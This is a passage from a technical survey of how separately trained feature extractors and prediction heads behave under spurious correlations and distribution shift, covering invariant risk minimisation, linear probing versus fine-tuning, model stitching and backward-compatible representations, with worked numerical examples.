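Good calibration is not evidence that the extractor kept the information needed to predict the label. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives an example in which the true probability is either 0.9 or 0.1 but the model always outputs 0.5. This fits the cow and camel task when only the background is visible and the extractor returns the same features for every photograph. The output is perfectly calibrated because half the animals are cows, but losing the background information raises the squared loss by 0.16, and recalibrating the scores cannot recover that information.

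For log loss, the best achievable risk is the conditional entropy of the label, so the first term becomes

R(g) − R(f\*) = H(y | z) − H(y | x) = I(x; y) − I(z; y).

*On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) shows that, for finite sets, this equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | z). The divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In the example, the average is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 in natural units, which is all the information the background provided about the animal.

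*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) extends the idea to other losses through a family of divergences. For a loss between 0 and 1, the mutual-information bound limits the increase in minimum risk from discarding information to √(I(x; y | z)/2), with I measured in nats. In the example, the bound is 0.43 and the lowest achievable error rate rises from 10% to 50%, an increase of 0.40, so the bound can be fairly tight.

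All of this measures distance from f\*, which may be the wrong target for deployment. With the blurred photographs, the best head on an extractor that keeps the visible shape and drops the background has a risk of 0.16 under squared loss, which is 0.085 more than f\*'s 0.075. If the correlation between background and label reverses, f\*'s risk rises to 0.52, while the shape-only model's stays at 0.16.

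### A feature that mixes the signal with noise

An extractor can also make a model depend on something that was never correlated with the label. Suppose the label is a number s with mean 0 and variance 1. The input consists of s and an independent number n with mean 0 and variance 4. The true risk minimiser outputs s, ignores n and has zero risk. Now freeze an extractor that returns the single feature

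z = (s + n)/√2.

The least-squares head multiplies z by Cov(s, z)/Var(z) = (1/√2)/2.5, so the model predicts 0.2s + 0.2n. Its excess risk is

E[(0.2s + 0.2n − s)²] = 0.64 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8.

The label-irrelevant feature n now accounts for four fifths of the variance in the predictions, even though 0.2 is the best weight the head can use with this extractor. A larger weight would recover more of s but also add more of n.

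These variances alone don't determine which of the four sources produces the 0.8. If s and n are Gaussian, the best head of any form is linear, so the whole 0.8 comes from information the extractor discarded. Now suppose s is always ±1 and n is always ±2, with the same variances as before. The sum s + n then takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, which correspond to s = 1, −1, 1 and −1. The feature determines the label exactly, so the extractor has discarded nothing, and the whole 0.8 comes from restricting the head to be linear. A more flexible head would therefore remove the error in this case, but would not reduce it in the Gaussian case.

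The Gaussian version also shows the two remaining sources of excess risk. A head fitted where n has variance 16 would predict (s + n)/17, which adds 0.10 to the excess risk on the original distribution. Fitting the head on 40 examples from the original distribution instead adds about 0.02.

If the variance of n rises after the head is fitted, and the head keeps its weight on n, the excess risk rises too. At a variance of 16, it is 0.64 + 0.04 × 16 = 1.28. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1, so the model does worse than one that ignores its input whenever the variance of n is above 9.

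Even a small contribution from n to the extracted feature raises the risk. If the extractor returns s·cos θ + n·sin θ, the excess risk of the best linear head is 4 sin²θ/(cos²θ + 4 sin²θ), which is already 0.11 at θ = 10°. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, does worse still. If it can keep only one feature, it returns n, because n has variance 4 and s has variance 1. This discards s entirely, so the best head can only predict zero. Joint training with the same single linear feature would select s, which reduces the risk to zero.

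### Measurements on self-supervised extractors

Separate training is standard in self-supervised learning, where an extractor learns from unlabelled data and a linear head, or "probe", then learns from labels. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split the risk of such a model into four parts:

- approximation error, the risk of the best possible combination of extractor and head with the given architectures
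- usability error, the extra risk from learning the extractor by self-supervision, even with unlimited data
- probe generalisation error, from fitting the head on a finite sample
- encoder generalisation error, from training the extractor on a finite sample.

Subtracting the lowest possible risk from the first part turns this into a decomposition of excess risk. Dubois and colleagues isolate the extractor's sampling error, which the formula derived above includes in its first two terms. But their usability error doesn't distinguish information the extractor discarded from information it kept in a form that a linear head cannot use, so it would be the same for both versions of the s + n example.

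Retraining a large extractor to estimate each term would take too much compute, so Dubois and colleagues keep one extractor and change the data on which they fit and test the head. The head's training error estimates the risk with unlimited data. Testing the head on images used to train the extractor but not the head adds the head's sampling error, and testing it on the ordinary test set adds the extractor's as well. The training error of a supervised network with the same architecture estimates the approximation error. These estimates work only if the extractor was also trained on the head's training images, which limits their use under distribution shift.

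The study tested 169 extractors on ImageNet. Usability error was the largest in the early models, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation error then became the largest. Approximation error was negligible. The researchers trained only 14 of the extractors themselves, and they warn of selection bias in the rest.

Reducing one of the two main errors tends to increase the other. An extractor with constant output prevents the head from overfitting but gives it no information for prediction. An extractor that gives every input its own coordinate lets a linear head fit any training set, but the head learns nothing about new inputs. In the measurements, when the head had all the labels, a ResNet trained with the SwAV method reached 76% accuracy and a vision transformer trained with the MSN method reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, the ResNet reached 37%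 and the transformer 63%.

The size of the representation partly controls this trade-off. For one vision transformer, Dubois and colleagues reduced the number of features from 1,536 to 384 without retraining. Accuracy with all labels barely changed (77.3% to 77.0%), while accuracy with three images per class rose from 49.6% to 57.9%. A smaller representation can therefore be better when labels are scarce, even if it has discarded some information.

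The training objective also affects usability. Generative objectives, which train a network to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, had high usability error. The suggested explanation is that they preserve information about the input without making it accessible to a linear head. Contrastive objectives had lower usability error. They train the extractor to give similar features to two altered copies of one image, such as two crops, and different features to different images. Dubois and colleagues attribute the linear usability of these features to the objective's use of dot products, which a linear head also computes. They cite theoretical work by Saunshi, Tosh, HaoChen and others.

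Whether such features suffice for a particular label depends on the alterations, as a linear version of the s and n example shows. Suppose that s has correlation ρₛ between the two copies and n has correlation ρₙ, with their variances unchanged. A feature as + bn then has correlation

(a²ρₛ + 4b²ρₙ)/(a² + 4b²)

between copies. This is a weighted average of ρₛ and ρₙ, so the most stable single feature is s alone or n alone, whichever the alterations disturb less. An objective that maximises this correlation keeps s when the alterations scramble n, even though n has the larger variance and PCA would have kept it. It loses s when the alterations scramble s instead. With room for several features, it keeps the most stable ones, and a linear head suffices if the label is a linear combination of those. Nothing in this argument favours a core feature over a spurious one. If the grass survives cropping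 as well as the cow does, the objective has no reason to drop it.

### When a separate first stage keeps what ERM neglects

Training without labels can also protect core features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, study a case where ERM neglects them because they are noisier than the spurious ones. They model the label as

y = x₁β + ε_core,

where x₁ contains the core features, and β has length 1. In training, the spurious features are x₂ = yγᵀ + ε_spu, a noisy copy of the label along a direction γ of length 1. At deployment the copy disappears and x₂ = ε_spu. The two noises are independent of each other, with variances η²_core and η²_spu in each coordinate.

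Both x₁β and x₂γ estimate the label with some error, and the best training predictor weights them according to their noise. It puts a weight of

α = η²_spu/(η²_core + η²_spu)

on the core estimate and 1 − α on the spurious one. This is a case of direct influence. At deployment, Ye and colleagues refit the head on new data, so the question is whether the features still allow a good predictor.

For example, suppose a model has one core input, x₁, one spurious input, x₂, and a single learned feature, αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂. At deployment x₂ is pure noise, so the feature is a mixture of signal and noise, like (s + n)/√2, and refitting the head can only rescale it. The table gives the excess risk relative to the best deployment predictor, which uses x₁ alone, assuming x₁ has variance 1.

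| Core noise variance | Spurious noise variance | Core weight α | Excess risk after refitting the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.62 |

Ye and colleagues prove the general result for a two-layer linear network with m features, trained by gradient descent with very small steps on unlimited data. Their first theorem says that, if η_core < η_spu and the learned weights stay away from zero, the deployment risk after refitting is at most

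(1 + η²_core/η²_spu)

times the optimum, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t over training time t. The factor is always below 2 and approaches 1 when the core noise is comparatively small.

A second theorem covers η_core > η_spu. If the core part of the learned weights has full rank, the ratio of the risk to the optimum is eventually at least

1 + (η²_core/2η²_spu) · min(1, κ).

The number κ depends on the covariance of the core features and on the learned weights, and it shrinks if those weights are small. The strength of this lower bound therefore depends on these quantities as well as the noise levels, although the paper's summary in words suggests that only the noise levels matter.

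The proposed remedy, also called Freeze then Train, applies PCA to a pretrained network's features on the training data and freezes the leading components, which make up a fraction p of the final representation. A second copy of the network then learns the remaining features by ERM, together with a head on the full set of features. A third theorem states that, after the head is refitted on these features, the deployment risk approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/t for almost all noise levels.

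The reason is easiest to see with two inputs, one core and one spurious. PCA and ERM each return a mixture of the two. These mixtures usually differ, and when they do, a linear head can combine them to recover the core input. The theorem excludes one value of the core noise, which in the two-input case is the value at which PCA and ERM return the same mixture.

The result assumes that the core signal lies within the k directions in which x₁ varies most, that the variances along those directions exceed both noise variances, and that PCA keeps more than k features. An analogous condition fails in the earlier example, where the useful input had low variance and PCA with one feature discarded it. A first stage trained without labels therefore preserves core features only when they are prominent in the inputs.

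To test the theory on images, Ye and colleagues added core noise by flipping a share of the labels, and kept the spurious noise on Waterbirds at 5%. They refitted the head on balanced data, also with noisy labels, and measured worst-group accuracy against the correct labels.

| Flipped labels | ERM features (p = 0) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | PCA features only (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.2% |
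| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

ERM training improved on the pretrained features when the core noise was below 5% and damaged them when it was higher, close to the predicted threshold. This agreement is impressive for a theory of linear networks, but it could be chance, since it comes from one dataset with one level of spurious noise. Pairs of digits and photographs showed a similar pattern across 25 combinations of noise, with results ranging from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. On CelebA, Freeze then Train was only 0.3 points better than ERM on average.

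In the last column of the table, where 10% of labels were flipped, the PCA features alone did as well as any combination. Those features came from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which suggests that the benefit comes more from preserving a good pretrained extractor than from unsupervised learning as such. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that PCA would not work on a randomly initialised network, and that their method may do no better than ERM if the unsupervised stage misses the core features.

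### Invariant risk minimisation as an extractor objective

Freeze then Train keeps extra features in case ERM has neglected something. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) takes the opposite approach and tries to remove information that f\* would use. It needs data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries. In Arjovsky and colleagues' formulation, it looks for an extractor φ and a head w that minimise the total risk over the environments e,

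Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), subject to w being an optimal head for φ in every environment.

Suppose the background agrees with the animal 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, while the blurred shape agrees with it 80% of the time in both. The best head on the background outputs 0.8 for grass in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single head is optimal in both. The constraint therefore excludes the background but allows the shape, for which the same head is optimal in both countries.

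This constrained problem is hard to solve, so researchers usually replace the constraint with a penalty. The practical version, IRMv1, penalises the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to a scaling factor on the model's output.

#### Why two environments may not be enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed how invariant risk minimisation can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, the label is y = ±1. The core features are Gaussian, with mean yμ_c and variance σ²_c in every environment. The dₑ environmental features have mean yμₑ and variance σ²ₑ, both of which can change between environments. The input is an invertible function of both sets of features.

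For linear extractors, if the number of environments E exceeds dₑ, then under mild conditions any solution that satisfies the constraint and uses its features relies on core features alone. If E ≤ dₑ and the environmental means are linearly independent, there is a solution that also uses environmental features and satisfies the constraint. It has a lower training risk, so the IRM objective ranks it higher.

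Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features, with all variances equal to 1 and environmental means of (2, 1) in the first environment and (1, 2) in the second. Each feature on its own changes in strength between environments, so it would violate the constraint. But the sum of the two, divided by √2, has mean 2.12 in both environments, so its optimal head is the same in both and it satisfies the constraint.

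This combination of environmental features alone classifies 98% of training examples correctly. A single core feature with mean 1 and variance 1 would classify 84% correctly, so the environmental combination looks better in every training environment. If the environmental means reverse sign at deployment, its accuracy drops to 2%. A third environment with means (1, 1) would have shown that the combination depends on the environment, because its mean there is only 1.41. Real photographs may have hundreds of properties that vary with location, and few datasets have that many environments.

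For nonlinear extractors, the failure does not depend in the same way on having too few training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an extractor that returns only core features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, the resulting predictor can match the intended one on all but about 4 in a million training examples, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it behaves like ERM on nearly every example. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough there, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks with the new environment's distance from the training ones.

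This proves that the objective permits a bad solution, but not that gradient descent finds one. Still, it removes the main argument for the method, which was that satisfying the objective would guarantee stable predictions. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the results to several alternatives, including penalties on differences in risk between environments.

Later work describes the gap between the objective and the available data in similar terms. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the practical problem "doubly underspecified", because researchers see only some environments and finitely many examples from each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors.

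Screening causes a different problem. In sharp photographs, the shape determines the animal, so if an extractor keeps both shape and background, its optimal head ignores the background in every environment. The extractor therefore satisfies the constraint without removing anything, and a head fitted on a finite sample may still use the background. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues proposed a remedy that *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes as IRM with an added information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations with less information about the input.

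#### Tests of invariant training

Practical results depend heavily on how researchers build the environments. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Dranker and colleagues found little improvement over ERM on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Grunenwald and colleagues report that the method in that study did better when the environments differed in how common a known bias was than when they were natural genres of text.

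Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments use such constructed environments. IRM's advantage over ERM shrank when they made the two training environments more alike, and with identical environments IRM behaves like ERM. They also tested IRM on biographies labelled with profession. Gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. On test data with this association fully reversed, ERM averaged 43.4% accuracy over ten pairs of professions, compared with 78.8% for IRM.

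The gain was larger for professions with similar meanings, such as physician and nurse (43.9 points on average, against 26.9 for dissimilar ones), probably because the text then contains fewer other clues. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem on the number of environments may explain why two environments were enough, since the experimenters varied essentially one spurious property and so had more environments than spurious properties. However, text features do not follow the theorem's Gaussian model.

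A shortcut with some meaning of its own was harder to remove. In film reviews with inserted actors' names, a moderate penalty raised accuracy on new data only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names from 57.4% under ERM to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

These experiments provide little evidence about IRM as a way to train an extractor, because the language model stayed frozen and only the linear head was trained. Ye and colleagues tested this more directly by training whole image networks with each method, then refitting the head on data from the deployment distribution. Any remaining difference between the methods should therefore come mainly from the features.

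| Data | Accuracy with ERM features | Accuracy with IRM features |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group, average over noise levels | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 91.7% | 72.4% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 76.6% | 48.3% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 83.3% | 64.4% |

On the last three datasets, invariant training produced features with much less information that a linear head could use. Ye and colleagues used the default settings for invariant training on these datasets, so a badly chosen penalty could explain part of the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a related point about two large benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS, where model selection, data coverage and equal tuning budgets could matter as much as the choice of method.

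## When the head meets features unlike those it was fitted on

A head's weights suit the distribution of features they were fitted on. That distribution can later change even if the distribution of inputs doesn't, because the extractor may process inputs it was trained on differently from new ones, or because somebody has changed the extractor since. In the excess-risk decomposition, the resulting error belongs to the term for fitting the head to the wrong distribution.

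### Reusing the extractor's training data

An extractor trained with labels can memorise its training examples. Its features then predict the label more reliably on those examples than on new ones, so a head fitted on the same examples gives the features too much weight.

In the simplest case, the label y has mean 0 and variance 1, and the extractor returns a single feature z. On memorised examples z = y, so the least-squares head has a weight of 1 and makes no errors. On new examples z = y + e, where e is independent noise with variance 1. A head with weight w then has a mean squared error of

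E[(w(y + e) − y)²] = (w − 1)² + w².

The fitted weight of 1 gives an error of 1.0, which is no better than always predicting zero. The best weight for new examples is 0.5, which halves the error to 0.5. For noise of variance v, the avoidable part of the error is v²/(1 + v). This is 0.01 at v = 0.1 and 3.2 at v = 4, so mild memorisation adds little error.

Something very close to this can happen with target encoding, a common way of handling categories such as postcodes. It replaces each category with the average label of its training examples. If a postcode occurs only once, its feature is that example's own label.

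When the head uses only one feature, giving it too large a weight doesn't change the sign of the prediction, so a classifier would make the same decisions. With several features, their relative weights are also wrong, which can change the sign. Suppose y is ±1, the noise is Gaussian, and a second feature equals y plus separate noise of variance 1 on both old and new examples. The fitted head gives the memorised feature a weight of 1 and the other 0, and classifies 84% of new examples correctly, whereas equal weights would classify 92% correctly.

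Real networks, such as the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues, can fit their training images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. A head refitted on those training images would have almost no errors to learn from.

The usual remedy is to fit the head on examples that the extractor was not trained on. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) describes a systematic way of doing this when combining the predictions of several models. The procedure divides the data into parts, trains the lower-level models on all parts but one, and records their predictions on the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example predictions from models that were not trained on it. The procedure then trains a higher-level model on these predictions and retrains the lower-level models on all the data for later use.

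Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, follows the same plan. Its stacking tools split the training data into five parts by default, and its target encoder also computes training features from held-out parts. A small mismatch remains because the final lower-level models are trained on more data than the models that produced the recorded predictions.

The procedure does not carry over directly to the hidden features of neural networks. Different networks' predictions of the same label mean the same thing, but coordinate 12 of one network may not correspond to coordinate 12 of another. Researchers therefore usually train one extractor and set aside a single set of examples for the head. This avoids mixing coordinate systems but leaves less data for the extractor.

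### How fine-tuning changes some features and not others

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained extractor, adds a new head, and trains both together. Linear probing trains only the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that fine-tuning can produce a head that suits the features of the training inputs but not those of other inputs.

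Their argument uses a two-layer linear model, f(x) = v·Bx, where the matrix B is the extractor and v is the head. For squared loss on one training example, the gradient with respect to B is

2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x (xᵀu = 0), training does not change Bu, where B is the feature extractor. The extractor therefore changes only in directions that the training inputs span, but a change to the head affects the output for every input.

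Suppose the label is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained extractor returns exactly the right feature, (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Even if x₂ = 0 in all training examples, linear probing finds the correct head weight, √2, so the model predicts correctly for every input.

If fine-tuning starts with a head weight of zero, the extractor's weight on x₁ grows along with the head weight, while its weight on x₂ stays at 0.71. With very small steps, the difference between the squares of the head weight and the weight on x₁ stays constant. Training ends when their product is 1, at a head weight of 0.88 and an extractor weight of 1.13. The model then predicts x₁ + 0.62x₂, because a head weight of 0.88 is right for the enlarged response to x₁ but too small for the unchanged response to x₂.

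Kumar and colleagues prove a general lower bound for models with more inputs than the training data span. If inputs at deployment have variance 1 in every direction, the root mean squared error is at least

(cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε.

Here k is the number of features, w\* contains the true weights, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained feature directions and the directions missing from training. φ measures how poorly the initial head matches the correct one, and ε is an upper limit on the pretrained extractor's distance from an ideal one. If we add a third input with no effect to the example so that the theorem applies, the bound is 0.24 and the actual error is 0.38.

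The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not remove the problem. But when the pretrained features are poor, ε is large and the bound is uninformative. Fine-tuning also has an advantage on the training distribution, because it can correct imperfect features, which probing leaves unchanged.

The role of φ suggests a remedy, fitting the head by linear probing before fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, probing already fits the training data exactly, so the gradients during fine-tuning are zero and the parameters don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove that this sequence works when the pretrained features are perfect, though probing alone would also work in that case.

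### The ten-shift comparison

Kumar and colleagues took networks pretrained by contrastive learning or on images and captions, adapted them to six image datasets, and tested them on ten shifted ones. They chose the settings without using shifted data.

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, average of 6 | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
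| Shifted data, average of 10 | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet (trained on sketches, tested on other styles) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| STL (trained on CIFAR-10) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a close copy of CIFAR-10) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Probing was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the training data, as one would expect from the theory. However, the average gap depends heavily on DomainNet and two difficult versions of ImageNet, one made up of artistic renditions. On the other seven datasets, probing was ahead by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Probing followed by fine-tuning has more consistent support, since it was more accurate than plain fine-tuning on every dataset in the table.

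Kumar and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17, a dataset of animal photographs whose shifted images show different subtypes, such as brown bears instead of black bears. The average distance was 0.0188 for images from the training distribution and 0.0167 for shifted images. This difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the linear model, where some features do not move at all. Probing before fine-tuning reduced the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. These results confirm that a good initial head limits changes to the extractor, but they are weaker evidence that uneven changes caused the errors.

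Ordinary overfitting late in training does not explain the gap between fine-tuning and probing. When the researchers chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, while probing tuned the same way reached 67.1%.

### Why the size of the head matters

In 2024, Tomihari and Sato extended the analysis to classification in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They analysed fine-tuning with the neural tangent kernel, which they used as a linear approximation around the pretrained weights.

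Let V be the matrix of head weights at the start of fine-tuning, and let δ be the difference between the correct labels and the predicted probabilities. The change in the features is proportional to Vᵀδ. The resulting change in the output is proportional to VVᵀδ, because the head multiplies the features by V. With a head ten times as large, a tenth of the feature change therefore produces the same change in output.

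Probing reduces feature change in two ways. It makes δ smaller, as Kumar and colleagues' explanation also implies, and under log loss it tends to make V larger. Tomihari and Sato tested this on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. On one natural language inference dataset, probing increased the norm of the head from 0.78 to 31. By one measure, the features moved 21.6 from their pretrained values after plain fine-tuning and 4.7 when probing came first. They also rescaled the head directly before fine-tuning, and larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. This is better evidence that the size of the head affects feature change than the correlation alone.

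A large head can make predictions overconfident. On the same dataset, the average calibration error was about 21% with or without probing first, but the error in the worst-calibrated range of predictions was 64% with probing and 53% without. Dividing all outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the 64% to 14% and the 53% to 26%. The kernel analysis covers only one pass of gradient descent in the linear approximation, so it describes the beginning of fine-tuning better than the end.

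### Later tests of probing before fine-tuning

More recent results support the claim that fine-tuning can damage features, but not the view that probing first reliably prevents it.

*EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared fine-tuning with a probe trained on frozen features, using models pretrained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions, and the outcome depended strongly on the model. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24, while CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25. The researchers attribute the losses to feature distortion, but they did not test probing followed by fine-tuning.

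*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) tested probing followed by fine-tuning on PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Average accuracy on shifted datasets rose from 37.2% for the pretrained model to 62.6% with plain fine-tuning, 59.3% with probing and then fine-tuning, and 55.0% with probing alone. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning did well because it kept the structure and objective used in pretraining. That would fit Kumar and colleagues' theory, in which much of the damage comes from a new head that starts far from the correct one. The low initial accuracy also suggests that the pretrained features needed to change. The experiment used LoRA, which restricts updates to low-rank changes in the weights, so it did not directly test unrestricted fine-tuning.

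Boursier and Flammarion (2026) raise a theoretical objection in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. In their model, the label is a sum of m + 1 ReLU features. Pretraining has already found m of them, and fine-tuning has to learn the last one.

Probing cannot learn the missing feature, so it compensates by adjusting the weights of the others. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the missing feature has a positive average. The model has no constant term to account for that average, so probing makes up part of it by giving the other features slightly larger weights. With 20 known features in perpendicular directions and unlimited data, each gets a weight of about 1.04 instead of the correct 1. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, these weights have to change back, and the known features change with them.

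In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, probing first delayed the distortion, but by the end the known features had deteriorated about as much as under plain fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the extractor preserved them almost completely, as did penalising changes to the extractor's pretrained weights. Both methods needed more epochs.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in the limit where the head adjusts instantly, the new feature can be learned from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, however many features are already known. The proof assumes perpendicular features, perfect pretraining on the known ones, and an input dimension at least on the order of m². Kumar and colleagues' proof leaves out the case where the extractor still lacks a necessary feature, since the head then cannot start close to its final value.

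### Replacing the extractor under a fixed head

Fine-tuning adjusts the head along with the extractor, but when an organisation replaces the extractor and keeps the old head, the head isn't adjusted. The new extractor may then be useless with the old head, even if it is as accurate as the old extractor when paired with its own head.

Suppose the old extractor returns (s, n), where s is the animal's shape and n is noise, and the head has weights (1, 0). A new extractor returns the same numbers in the order (n, s). A head with weights (0, 1) would give the same predictions as before, but the old head now uses only the noise and is right half the time. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, the features Aφ(x) with head weights A⁻ᵀw give the same output as φ(x) with weights w. Accuracy therefore cannot determine which of these coordinate systems a network will use.

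Image search makes the problem expensive. A search system may store features for millions of images, and it compares each query with them. If a new extractor uses different coordinates, the operator has to process the whole collection again. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed training the new extractor φ to work with both its own head and the old one:

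loss(new head, φ) + λ · loss(old head, φ).

The old head stays fixed, so the second term favours features that the old head can already use. Shen and colleagues count an update as compatible if searching the old collection with new query features is more accurate than searching it with old query features. A simpler method, which penalises the distance between the new and old features of each image, failed this test.

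They report compatibility in face recognition with minimal loss of accuracy. But *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) states that this family of methods makes features less able to distinguish between classes in order to match imperfect old features. Some loss is plausible, since an extractor that must suit an old head has less freedom to improve.

### Stitching two networks together

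Another approach, model stitching, leaves both networks unchanged and trains a small layer to translate between them. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a single linear layer is often enough when the networks have the same architecture, even if they started from different random weights or used different training methods. In such cases, the new features contain the information the old head needs, but arranged differently. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) applies the method to automated driving, where a driving policy has to keep working after the perception model is updated.

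Successful stitching does not show that two networks use the same features. Suppose the old head uses the animal's shape, while the new extractor returns only the background. If the two agree in the usual nine out of ten training photographs, the best linear translation multiplies the background by 0.8 and passes the result to the head in place of the shape. The stitched model classifies 90% of the training photographs correctly, although the networks have no feature in common. If the correlation reverses, its accuracy drops to 10%.

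*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes the same problem in trained networks, citing experiments that successfully stitched together networks trained to use different visual cues. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a stitching layer can use activation directions that have no effect on the source network's own behaviour. A stitching layer can also translate the output of an extractor that returns both shape and background into that of one that returns only shape, but it cannot recover the background in reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) often found this asymmetry and recommends testing both ways. For spurious features, the stitched model also needs a test on data where the correlation fails.

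### Training an extractor without a particular head

An extractor and head trained together can come to depend on each other's peculiarities, which is called co-adaptation. Yosinski and colleagues showed this in 2014 by splitting trained networks in two, freezing the first part, and retraining the second from random weights. The retrained networks often performed worse than the originals, even though the frozen features were the same.

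Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization*, tried to prevent co-adaptation by training the extractor with a new head at every step. At each step, they drew a few examples from every class, fitted a temporary head to them from random starting weights, updated the extractor to reduce the loss under that head, and then discarded the head. After the last step, they froze the extractor and fitted a permanent head on its features.

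The temporary heads differ because they are fitted to different examples, so the extractor has to produce features that work with all of them. The easiest way is to give every example of a class the same features, since any sample then leads to the same head. Sato and colleagues prove that this happens for two classes under restrictive conditions. These include that the heads are linear and fitted to one example per class, and that the extractor minimises the average loss over heads for every training example simultaneously. They also report high test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even when the final head is fitted on a single example per class.

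This method reduces dependence on a particular head, but not necessarily on a spurious feature. With the same nine-in-ten correlation, a random cow and a random camel will both have their usual backgrounds 81% of the time, so most temporary heads could use the background. The method also doesn't make separately trained extractors interchangeable, because the theorem establishes that each class collapses to a point but not where that point lies.

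### What pretraining can repair

Methods that preserve pretrained features are useful only if those features help with the shift. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two kinds of failure. The first is poor extrapolation, where a model fails on inputs unlike any in its training data, such as night photographs when it was trained only on daylight ones. The second is bias in the training data, where every kind of input was present but a misleading correlation shaped the model's predictions, as can happen when cows on sand are rare in the training data but present.

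Their theorem concerns logistic regression on training inputs that span only part of the input space. If the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to

ŵ = w_ref + (the part of w_init perpendicular to all training inputs).

The vector w_ref depends only on the training data, and w_init contains the starting weights, which may come from pretraining. Pretraining therefore affects predictions only for inputs with a component outside the span of the training data. Within that span, the data determine the model completely, including any reliance on the background.

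As in Kumar and colleagues' model, the cause is that gradients vanish in directions missing from the training data. A model with only one layer therefore keeps its pretrained response in those directions. If a trainable head is added, that response can change, because the head multiplies the response in every direction.

The theorem does not cover linearly separable data, for which the logistic loss has no minimum, so it applies more directly to the blurred photographs than to the sharp ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the distinction on image networks. They measured effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy expected of a model trained from scratch that is equally accurate on the original distribution.

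Pretrained models, including those probed before fine-tuning, had almost no effective robustness to two artificial shifts in which the test data contained nothing new. One shift removed a correlation between the label and a colour tint, and the other changed how common each class was. The models had substantial effective robustness when the test images had a tint never seen in training or were upside down.

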